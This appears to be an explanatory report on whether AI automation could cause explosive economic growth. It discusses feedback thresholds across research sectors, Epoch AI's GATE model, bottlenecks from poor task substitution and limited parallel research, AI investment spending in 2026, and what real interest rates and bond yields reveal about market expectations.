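| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum of feedbacks | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 7.53f | 13% |
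| Software and chip research | 6f | 17% |
| Chip research alone | 5f | 20% |
| Everything except chip research | 2.53f | 40% |
| Software research alone | f | about 100% |
| General research alone | 0.53f | out of reach |

"Explosive" in the paper means that the growth rate keeps rising, so an economy just past one of these thresholds might be growing quite slowly. Below the threshold, AI still speeds up growth, and the effect increases steeply as the economy gets closer. If the feedbacks sum to 0.5, each round is half as large as the last, and all the rounds together double the original improvement. The feedbacks reach 0.5 when AI does about 7% of tasks everywhere. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the economy's long-run growth rate would double when that share reaches 8%, more than halfway to the threshold.

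Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development. This is twice the 13%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic's covers only one company in one sector. If AI did 26% of all software research without help, it would add 0.26 to the sum, leaving 0.74 still needed. Automating 15% of chip research could supply most of that.

### Three simulations

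The condition determines whether growth accelerates, and the simulations in the paper show how quickly it might do so.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Sum of feedbacks | Years until output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 20% in all sectors | 1.51 | 9 |
| 15% in all sectors | 1.13 | 16 |

The first economy has weaker feedback than the second but explodes sooner, most likely because software improves quickly. A loop that runs mainly through software takes less time than one that depends on better chips and more capital. As with λ/β in a single field, the sum of the feedbacks doesn't determine the speed.

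The dates depend on several assumptions that the threshold doesn't. Davidson and colleagues start the simulated economy on an assumed growth path, which they calibrate to recent trends in AI progress. If everything in the economy moved half as fast from the start, six years would become twelve. The simulations also use investment rates that the authors themselves call unrealistic. A lower rate would delay the explosion without preventing it, because the investment share doesn't appear in the condition. (This holds only if the share eventually settles at some level. If it kept falling as the economy grew, the loop through output would weaken.)

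An appendix to the paper contains slower results, and in the column Davidson and colleagues describe the six-year figure as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration. They add that output may take many decades to become infinite when the feedbacks are close to the threshold. For example, the feedbacks sum to only 1.05 at 14% automation in all sectors.

Another reason to doubt the early dates is that output can become infinite only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero. If designing a generation of chips and building the factories for it takes two years, only three generations fit into the six-year simulation. Still, a hyperbolic curve can describe the first part of an acceleration well even if it fails later. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that hyperbolic growth would probably stop fitting reality at an earlier date than exponential growth, but not necessarily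 at a lower level of technology.

The six-year simulation also assumes that AI workers produced by better software are useful in every sector. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter for most of the economy. If the improvements in software were entirely narrow, they would add AI labour to software research but to no other sector, and the feedbacks outside software would sum to 0.33. Software might then improve faster and faster while output growth rose only modestly.

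### The weight of chip research

Two thirds of the 7.53 in the formula comes from chip research. Luk (2025), an economist at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, calls this the main reason the threshold is so low. His conference presentation, *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"*, covers an earlier version of the paper. Luk calculates that with returns of 2 in chip research instead of 5, the threshold in all sectors rises from 13% to about 22%. By the same formula, it rises from 17% to 33% for software and chip research together, and from 20% to 50% for chip research alone.

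The figure of 5 is open to doubt because it ignores anything the industry gained from research in other fields. It also comes from the decades of Moore's law, when the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and Luk asks how stable it will be in future. He uses returns of 2 as an example, not a measurement, but his calculation shows how much the result depends on a single number.

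The six-year scenario is less sensitive to the returns to chip research, because AI does only 5% of that research in it. Its feedbacks still sum to 1.18 when those returns are 2. The returns to software research matter more, because they have to be above about 0.67 to keep the sum above one, and some published ranges extend below that.

General research hardly affects the 13% threshold. If its returns are three fifths instead of one third, its weight in the formula rises to about 1, but the threshold falls by less than one percentage point.

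Luk also asks how the result fits with much lower forecasts, such as Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.7% over ten years. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Acemoglu's calculation covers the use of AI in production and leaves out the research loops that account for most of the result. Both are compatible with small gains from AI at first, and they differ only on what follows.

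His point about slow adoption is harder to answer. Computers were widely used long before their effect showed up in productivity statistics. The shares in the formula count only tasks that AI actually does. Cunningham and colleagues likewise distinguish being able to automate research from actually automating it, since slow adoption or regulation could keep people doing the work. So even if AI could do 13% of all tasks, the economy might stay below the threshold for years.

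The model also treats the shares as given, although companies decide what to automate. Luk notes that their incentive to automate depends on the prices of labour and capital. If automation lowered wages, for example, companies would have less reason to automate the next task.

### When tasks are poor substitutes

The most important assumption is probably that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Each tenfold increase in AI labour then raises a sector's labour input by the same factor as the last, even if AI labour is already abundant and people still do 80% of the tasks. With a lower elasticity, those human tasks limit the gains from adding AI labour, and the effective values of f fall as AI labour accumulates. Davidson and colleagues call this endogenous dampening.

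The earlier task model shows how strong the dampening can be. Suppose AI does 20% of labour's tasks in every sector and starts out supplying as much labour per task as people do. A 1% increase in AI labour then raises each sector's labour input by 0.2%, the feedbacks sum to 1.51, and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is 0.5, the effective f falls to 13% once AI labour has grown by about 63%, and the sum drops below one. After a tenfold increase, f is 2.4% and the sum is 0.18. Even with an elasticity of 0.9, well above the usual estimates, the sum falls below one after AI labour has grown about 80-fold.

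Growth can therefore accelerate but stop accelerating early. If AI does a fixed set of tasks, any elasticity below one eventually ends the acceleration, so the simulated dates can't be taken as forecasts.

AI might also take over more tasks as it improves. Davidson and colleagues show that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if this happens fast enough. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, AI's share of tasks has to rise from 20% to 44% to keep the effective f at 20% while AI labour grows tenfold. The share has to reach 71% after a second tenfold increase and 89% after a third. If AI labour grows hyperbolically, each tenfold increase takes less time than the last, so automation has to speed up as well.

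The economy has to cross the 13% threshold only once if the elasticity is one, but with a lower elasticity, crossing it starts an acceleration that lasts only as long as AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough. That might not happen with company and care, Luk's examples, which will remain weak links if people insist on having other people provide them.

### Using more researchers at once

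The combined loop is strong partly because output can fund more research, but it is uncertain how much research an economy can usefully buy at any one time. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

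Standard models include a mild version of this problem, because λ is usually below one. But they still assume that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

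He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which determines how many researchers can work productively at once. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory changes at the same time and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the number of researchers or the ability to use them.

The outcome depends on how fast this ability improves. If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the conventional condition for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

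This constraint could matter more for the combined loop than for software alone. When software, chips and output all add AI researchers, the number of researchers grows faster and sooner reaches the limit on how many can work together. The formula for the four sectors does not include such a limit, because the estimates of r come from a period when, in Trammell's view, the number of researchers was usually the scarcer input.

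Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AIs doing research can share code and results without years of training, which might allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to share biases, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

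Hardly anyone has measured the limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, and observing at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate the others' work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit can rise.

### Measuring the loop in AI research

Task shares are hard to observe, so a test based on productivity would help. Cunningham and colleagues build on the four-sector model and draw the economy as a network, where the strength of each arrow is an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total feedback is the sum of the strengths of all loops.

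In their basic model of AI, better algorithms make further algorithms easier or harder to find, which is one loop. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to improve the algorithms, which is the second. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

ε₁ + ε₂ε₃ > 1

where ε₁ is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which researchers find improvements, ε₂ is the effect of AI capabilities on that rate, and ε₃ is the effect of better algorithms on capabilities. These elasticities can change over time, so an acceleration that sustains itself this year may not do so later. Shortages of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could all weaken the second loop.

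The paper measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. It roughly estimates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the estimated gain has been about 9% per point, though it appears to be rising.

The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. If engineers overestimate the help they get, the loop is further from the threshold than estimated. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish better data, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, computing power and data, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

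A result below 15% also doesn't rule out acceleration through the wider economy. The test is whether AI progress could keep accelerating with human labour and training compute held fixed, whereas in the four-sector model, better AI raises output, which pays for more chips. Algorithms have improved alongside rapid growth in computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues warn could slow if electricity or capital runs short.

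## Investment in computing power for AI

The combined loop needs output to pay for more chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* bases its chip prices on the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that cost about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that price, a dollar spent on chips buys roughly 10^18 operations a year for as long as the chips last.

The company can use these operations to train a model, to run it for customers or to test ideas for better algorithms. Training is a fixed cost, because the company can copy the finished model onto any number of chips. Running the model, or inference, uses computing power every time but brings in revenue. Experiments earn nothing directly, yet they took up about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues report. If the dollar leads to a more capable model, customers pay for more work, and the company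 can spend part of the revenue on more chips.

### How chips differ from other machinery

In GATE, ordinary capital loses 6.5% of its value a year and chips lose 30%. The 30% rate is based on the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Replacements fitted in 2017 often lasted more than three years, so 30% may slightly overstate the loss from wear alone.

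Chips also lose value because newer ones are better. GATE starts with the computing power that a dollar buys growing by 27.5% a year, which more than halves the price of a computation in three years. An old chip still performs as many operations as it ever did, but its owner can charge only what the same work would cost on a new one. If investors want a 5% return, a new chip has to earn

5% + 30% + 27.5% = 62.5%

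of its price a year, compared with 11.5% for an ordinary machine.

Software has the opposite effect. A better chip design improves only new chips, but a better algorithm also makes the installed ones more useful. Let C be effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for the quality of the software. In GATE it changes at the rate

dC/dt = (g − δ)C + IHS

where g is the growth rate of software efficiency S, δ is the 30% depreciation, I is the value of the chips added and H is the computing power per dollar. Software efficiency starts out growing by 70% a year. Effective compute would therefore grow by 40% a year even if nobody bought another chip. The chips' owners don't necessarily gain, though. Their rivals' chips improve too, so the price of AI work falls, and a chip earns more only if customers buy enough extra work to make up for it.

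A trained model is also capital, and it becomes obsolete even faster than a chip. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that the training compute required for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a competitor could match a $1 billion training run a year later for about $170 million, even without cheaper chips. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a much faster fall of 16 to 60 times a year, based only on the models that reached each capability with the least compute so far. That would cut the cost of catching up to between $17 million and $63 million. Falling costs help users but leave the first company little time to earn back what it spent.

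### How GATE works

GATE models each step from investment to output in the world economy, starting in 2025. Each year an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also divides existing computing power between training AI systems and running them to do work.

Research follows the same equation as before, but with money in place of researchers. GATE starts from returns to research of 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software, and assumes that 1% more money buys only 0.35% more research labour. The returns to spending are therefore about 1.8 and 0.44. Doubling the budget eventually makes chips 3.5 times as efficient and software 1.35 times, and progress slows further as each technology approaches a ceiling. AI speeds up research only by raising output, and therefore the money available, not by doing any of the research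 itself. This rules out an explosion in software alone.

Buying chips in a hurry is expensive, because the industry has to build new factories, and each takes around two years. If x is the amount of computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the cost relative to the normal price is

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1)/(8x)

| Computing power added in a year | Cost relative to the normal price |
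|---|---|
| 10% of the stock | 1.3 times |
| 30%, enough to replace failures | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the effective compute used in the largest training run. The share starts at 10% and stays there until the largest run reaches about 4 × 10^30 operations, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase. It reaches 100% at about 3 × 10^36, a figure from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that drew on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. The largest run at the start of the simulation used 5 × 10^25. Using more computing power on each task can also make up for less training. In GATE, 100 times as much computing per task is equivalent to 10 times as much training, and the maximum gain is equivalent to about 300 times as much training.

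The remaining computing power runs "digital workers", each of which does as much of a task as one person. A digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the simplest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. Dividing these figures by 10^18 operations per dollar gives the value of the chips that run each digital worker.

| Tasks that AI can do | Effective compute required | Chips per digital worker at the hardest of these tasks | Output relative to the start |
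|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 1 cent | 1 |
| 30% | 8 × 10^31 | 50 cents | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 × 10^33 | $32 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 3 × 10^34 | $2,000 | 6.1 |
| 100% | 3 × 10^36 | $1 million | no ceiling from labour |

The last column is calculated from GATE's production function, assuming that digital workers are so plentiful that they no longer limit output, people move to the tasks that AI can't do, and ordinary capital stays the same. With GATE's elasticity of 0.61, output is proportional to 1/q^1.65, where q is again the share of tasks that need people.

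The first three rows explain much of GATE's behaviour. Digital workers for the easier half of all tasks cost next to nothing, so the economy gets nearly the full benefit as soon as a training run is large enough. Raising the share of automated tasks from 10% to 30% increases output by about 51%, which amounts to growth of 23% a year if it takes two years, but only 2.1% a year if it takes 20. The growth rate therefore depends mainly on how quickly automation advances, which is determined by how much the planner invests.

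The planner chooses investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. It knows the automation curve in advance and counts every benefit that AI brings to anyone, both of which encourage heavy early spending.

### What GATE predicts

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, reports that world output in the default simulation grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth of over 30% a year requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks. This surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back for longer.

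The default also puts growth at 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely to happen. They therefore tested three restraints that users can switch on:

- developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it
- investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks
- people whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks

With all three restraints included, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation. In the simplified calculation above, if the restraint on workers keeps all of them from moving, output is proportional to 1/q, and raising the automated share of tasks from 10% to 30% increases output by 29% instead of 51%. That is still a very large gain if it happens in a few years.

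Some of GATE's omissions make it underestimate growth. It leaves out general research, so technology outside AI never improves, and the growth rate levels off after full automation, as in an AK economy. Other omissions make it overestimate growth. GATE treats physical and mental tasks alike, though robots have advanced more slowly than software, and it assumes that businesses adopt AI as soon as it is profitable.

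The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin gave the 2027 forecast about one chance in a thousand. Their main objection, in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), is that no data determine the shape of the curve linking computing power to automation. Fradkin adds that automating a task may not be worth much. Software now writes the podcast's transcript, for example, but without it the hosts probably wouldn't have one. In GATE, by contrast, every task is essential. The same elasticity of substitution also applies to every pair of tasks, which Benzell finds hard to defend for jobs as unrelated as trimming hedges and driving buses.

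They also question the starting share of 10%. The paper uses this figure partly to match the share of world output spent on computing. The 10% covers only what computers do, so it isn't comparable with Jones and Tonetti's much higher estimate, which covers machines of all kinds.

### The $25 trillion gap

The GATE model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Actual spending was far lower. Figures from the research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, imply that nine large cloud companies had capital spending of about $465 billion in 2025, less than 2% of GATE's figure.

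The reasoning behind the $25 trillion is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and that full automation would let AI produce at least that much value. Spending $25 trillion is then worthwhile if it brings full automation forward by six months.

The gap is smaller when measured in chips. If all $25 trillion were spent on chips, GATE's cost formula and starting stock imply that it would add computing power only about three times as fast as $465 billion would. Nearly all the extra money would go toward the higher cost of adding chips faster. The result is therefore much better evidence of how much the planner values reaching full automation sooner than of how many chips the world should have bought.

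Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors spend less. Companies can't capture all the benefits, but allowing for this hardly changes GATE's investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go lowers that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than the actual figure. Investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes, or doubt that robots will be cheap. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main reason, and they treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

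The gap is probably better evidence against the assumption that the planner knows how much compute automation requires. GATE's range for the training compute needed for full automation is 10^33 to 10^41 operations, a factor of 100 million. Someone who doesn't know which end of that range is right has good reason not to invest a quarter of world output in AI. The uncertainty setting covers only a small part of this problem, because its planner still knows how much compute is required for up to 30% automation and doubts only whether automation will continue beyond that.

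Without the $25 trillion, the 23% growth forecast for 2027 is also unsupported, because it assumed the planner would buy huge amounts of computing power. But if AI took over another fifth of all tasks within two years, whenever that happened, output would still rise quickly, as long as GATE is right about how the remaining tasks limit output.

### The loop inside an AI company

Investment can feed back into AI long before it affects GDP noticeably. Cunningham and colleagues note that output in their economic model can also represent the revenue of a single AI company. A better AI model brings in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data to build an even better one. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening.

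Even if algorithms never improved, the loop would accelerate on its own when

v(t + d) > 1

where v is the percentage rise in revenue from a 1% more capable model, and t and d are the percentage rises in capability from 1% more training compute and 1% more data. Suppose that t and d add up to 0.5. Revenue then has to rise by more than 2% for every 1% gain in capability. If the total falls short of one, this loop can still add to the one through better algorithms.

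Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and Anthropic's has grown faster, while the world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year. If computing power had been the only cause, revenue would have risen by 0.92% for each 1% of extra computing power. The true response must be smaller, because part of the revenue growth came from better algorithms. On these rough figures, the feedback loop from revenue to chips and back to revenue probably doesn't accelerate by itself.

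Outside investors finance most of what AI companies spend, so for now investment depends more on expected revenue than on actual revenue. Companies also capture only part of the value they create. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots, and the answers imply benefits well above what the companies earn.

A loop inside one company also has limits that a loop in the whole economy does not. The company can buy more chips without moving their price much, but when all its rivals expand too, they run into the rising costs that GATE describes. It can also grow by taking customers from other businesses, which leaves total output unchanged. If AI companies together earned $100 billion and tripled their revenue every year, within six years they would earn more than the $50 trillion the world now pays its workers.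 Well before that, their growth would have to come from growth in the economy.

### Data as an accumulable input

GATE leaves out data, which could make its timelines too optimistic if AI companies run short of it. But data can also accumulate. A self-driving car records new situations as it drives, and some companies now record how their employees work to train AI on the recordings.

*Data-Driven Automation* models the data that improve machines as a by-product of production that, unlike chips, never wears out. Producing more therefore generates more data, which allows further automation. Data about one task can also help with others, so automation can spread from task to task.

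If the stock of capital is fixed, automation may be fast at first but eventually slows. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, if it falls in proportion to 1/t and reaches 10% after ten years, it takes another ten years to reach 5% and 80 more to reach 1%. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but not well enough to be cheaper than people.

The result changes completely when the economy can also invest in capital. Output then becomes infinite in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements, capital wears out quickly and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. A simplified version for an economy where machines do nearly everything shows why. Let output be

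Y = D^z K

where D is the stock of data and z is positive but may be small. If production creates data in proportion to output, and investment is also a constant share of output, D and K eventually grow together. Output is then proportional to K^(1+z). Any z above zero puts the exponent above one, and growth is hyperbolic.

A small z could make the acceleration extremely slow, as with Solow's exponent of 1.05. The assumption that data last forever also matters. Records of how an office works lose value when the office changes, and rapid growth would bring many such changes. If old data became less useful, the economy would have to keep replacing them, much as it replaces machines.

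The model also suggests that companies collect the wrong data. When tasks are poor substitutes, the economy would benefit from assigning more machines early to tasks with little data, because those tasks will hold back the rest. Individual firms ignore this benefit because the data they generate mostly help others later.

Cunningham and colleagues note that data may matter less than this because better algorithms could make up for a shortage. They point to earlier research by Anson Ho and others, which argues that most algorithmic progress has let AI learn more from the same data.

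### Spending and returns in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, a small example of the delays that GATE's cost formula represents.

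TrendForce expects spending by its wider group of nine companies, which includes Oracle and four Chinese firms, to rise by 106% to $957 billion in 2026. It forecasts more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper. That would be a rise of 60%, which is still very fast but slower than in 2026. Even if spending doubled every year from 2025, it would take almost six years to reach GATE's $25 trillion.

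Computing power grows faster than spending because chips keep improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles about every seven months. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce.

Demand appears strong. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (2026) reports in *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* that customers are queuing for cloud capacity and that orders run into 2028. It also reports that the boom has pushed free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, below zero.

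Returns on capital have generally fallen. A research note cited in *海外云厂商AI投入加速 云业务收入超预期* (2026), an article on the financial site 中财网, puts the return on invested capital at 6.89% for Microsoft, 3.43% for Google and 2.82% for both Amazon and Meta. The article doesn't say whether these returns are quarterly or annual. The note describes the fall as temporary, since companies pay for data centres before they earn anything from them, and adds that cloud revenue beat expectations. This is plausible, but early overinvestment would produce the same figures. The figures also cover whole companies, including search and online shopping, so they can't show whether the newest AI chips earn anything like the required 62.5% a year.

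More computing power also may not have been the main reason AI improved. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training run in GATE would have grown from 5 × 10^25 operations at the start of 2025 to 8 × 10^26 by the end of 2026.

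This fits the concept of effective compute in GATE, which includes gains from both better software and more chips. If software efficiency rose sixfold a year, a run of 10^26 operations in late 2026 would equal about 4 × 10^27 in GATE's 2025 units. Letting the AI model work on each task for as long as GATE allows would raise that to about 10^30, roughly a third of the level at which GATE's automation curve starts to rise.

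The chips may still have been necessary. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, which researchers use to find better algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a forecasting model in which investment in computing power also drives algorithmic progress. They doubt that computing power can keep growing at its current rate until 2030. If that growth slows, their model implies that algorithms will improve more slowly too.

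## Saving, finance and demand

Most of the models so far fix the investment share, though GATE has a planner who chooses how much to invest. Real households and companies decide how much to save, and machines that replace workers would change both the return on saving and who has income to save.

### Choosing how much to save

Economists describe the saving decision with the Euler equation. In words, people let their consumption grow faster when saving pays better, and more slowly when they are impatient or want to consume about the same amount every year. In symbols,

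consumption growth = (r − ρ)/η

where r is the return on saving after inflation and depreciation, and ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount consumption simply because it comes later. The preference for smooth consumption, η, is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. If η is 2, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar a quarter as much.

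With ρ at 2% and η at 2, a return of 5% leads to consumption growth of 1.5% a year, and a return of 30% leads to 14%. In an AK economy the return is A − δ, so with depreciation of 5%, a 30% return requires an A of 0.35. To grow by 14%, the economy must invest (14% + 5%)/0.35, or 54% of its output, about twice the share assumed in earlier examples. When saving responds to the return in this way, growth passes 30% once A exceeds 0.67, compared with 1.4 when the investment share is fixed at 25%. The result depends heavily on η. If η is 4, the same 30% return leads to growth of only 7%.

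A higher return doesn't always raise saving, because it also makes savers richer and lets them consume more now. Automation would also move income between people who save different amounts. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages currently save less than people who live mainly on capital, so a falling labour share could raise saving. In other models, retired people hold most of the capital and spend it quickly, so a falling labour share lowers saving.

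Trammell and Korinek argue that growth accelerates even if saving falls, as long as machines keep improving at a steady rate. The return on capital then rises exponentially, and dividing it by a constant η lowers growth at every date but doesn't stop it from accelerating. Suppose A starts at 0.4 and improves by 2% a year. Even with a very high η of 10, consumption growth rises from 3.3% to 7.3% a year after 35 years. The exception is an η that rises without limit as people get richer. To hold growth at 3.3% in this example, η would have to climb from 10 to about 22 over those 35 years. People would have to become so satisfied with what they had that they would hardly postpone consumption even for enormous returns.

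### Interest rates as a forecast

The Euler equation also works in reverse:

r = ρ + η × expected consumption growth

People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save now. They can't all borrow from one another, so the real (after-inflation) interest rate has to rise until they are willing to hold the existing capital. With the same ρ and η, expected growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 6%, and expected growth of 30% implies 62%.

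Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use interest rates to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. They point out that expecting either rapid growth or extinction would raise rates, because people who expect to be richer or to die have less reason to save. Share prices are a worse test because extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth would raise future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them.

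The paper uses data on inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and finds that higher long-term real rates have tended to be followed by faster growth. These bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the data cover few separate periods of 10 or 20 years. A larger data set of inflation forecasts for 89 countries gives similar results. In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded from the low real rates of January 2023 that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

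There is a third possibility, which is that investors considered it fairly likely but far from certain. Suppose they see a probability p that an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing in 30 years, because everyone is either hundreds of times richer or dead. A 30-year bond loses a fraction p of its value, which raises its yield, the annual return to someone who buys it and holds it to the end, by

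−ln(1 − p)/30

A 10% chance of a transformation adds only 0.35 percentage points to the real interest rate, while a 50% chance adds 2.3 points and a 90% chance adds 7.7. Low real rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of a transformation, but they don't show whether investors see a 10% chance or none.

The level of interest rates is also hard to interpret. The formula gives 6% for ordinary growth, about twice what inflation-linked US bonds pay. One reason for the gap is that people save in case of bad times and accept low returns on safe assets. If AI made the future more uncertain, more of this saving could push real rates down even as expected growth rose. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes another objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mostly brought new kinds of goods, for example, rich people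 might still value extra money, which would give them more reason to save.

### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) finds that long-term US government bond yields fell around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The paper examines 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. If investors expected AI to speed up growth, good news about AI should have raised yields.

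Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a forecasting site where users predict when general AI will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier near 17 of the releases and later near 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the 17. When the researchers compared the releases with randomly chosen dates, falls this large occurred by chance less than 1% of the time over the six weeks around a release, and about 4% of the time over twelve weeks. Another test that makes no assumption about how companies time their releases gave weaker results over the twelve-week period.

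In the simplest model, a fall in yields means that people expect slower growth or see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. The average release would have lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or nearly 1.5 points across all 30 releases. It seems unlikely that investors became so much more pessimistic mainly because of good news about AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also finds the size of the effect puzzling, because it implies that releases in 2023 and 2024 alone lowered long-term yields by 1.5 points.

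Several other explanations allow yields to fall while expected growth rises:

- AI might enrich people who own shares and hurt people who hold bonds. In a model by Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero.
- Gains from AI might go mainly to rich households, which save more of what they receive.
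- Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron calculate in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year would lower US yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in.

The evidence on the last explanation is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt had become safer. But PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* attributes about half of the fall in yields to a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for the risks of holding long-term bonds, rather than to lower expected interest rates.

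Models also differ on whether competition to own AI would affect interest rates before the technology arrives. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to be wealthy when AI arrives, because their wealth then determines how much AI labour they control. This raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. Maresca gets opposite results from different assumptions about who owns what, so low yields are weak evidence that investors expect little from AI.

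### Real interest rates in 2026

Real rates rose during 2026. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded at the end of March, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%. He called this the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what markets would demand if they expected 30% growth. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

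The nominal 30-year Treasury yield rose from 4.63% in late February to 5.66% in early October, then fell to about 5.3% by late November (Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields up to September came from higher real rates rather than higher expected inflation.

AI's contribution is less clear. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and a larger share to inflation and government deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of a one-point rise would correspond to expected growth that is 0.1 points a year higher, with η at 2, or to a 6% chance of a transformation within 30 years.

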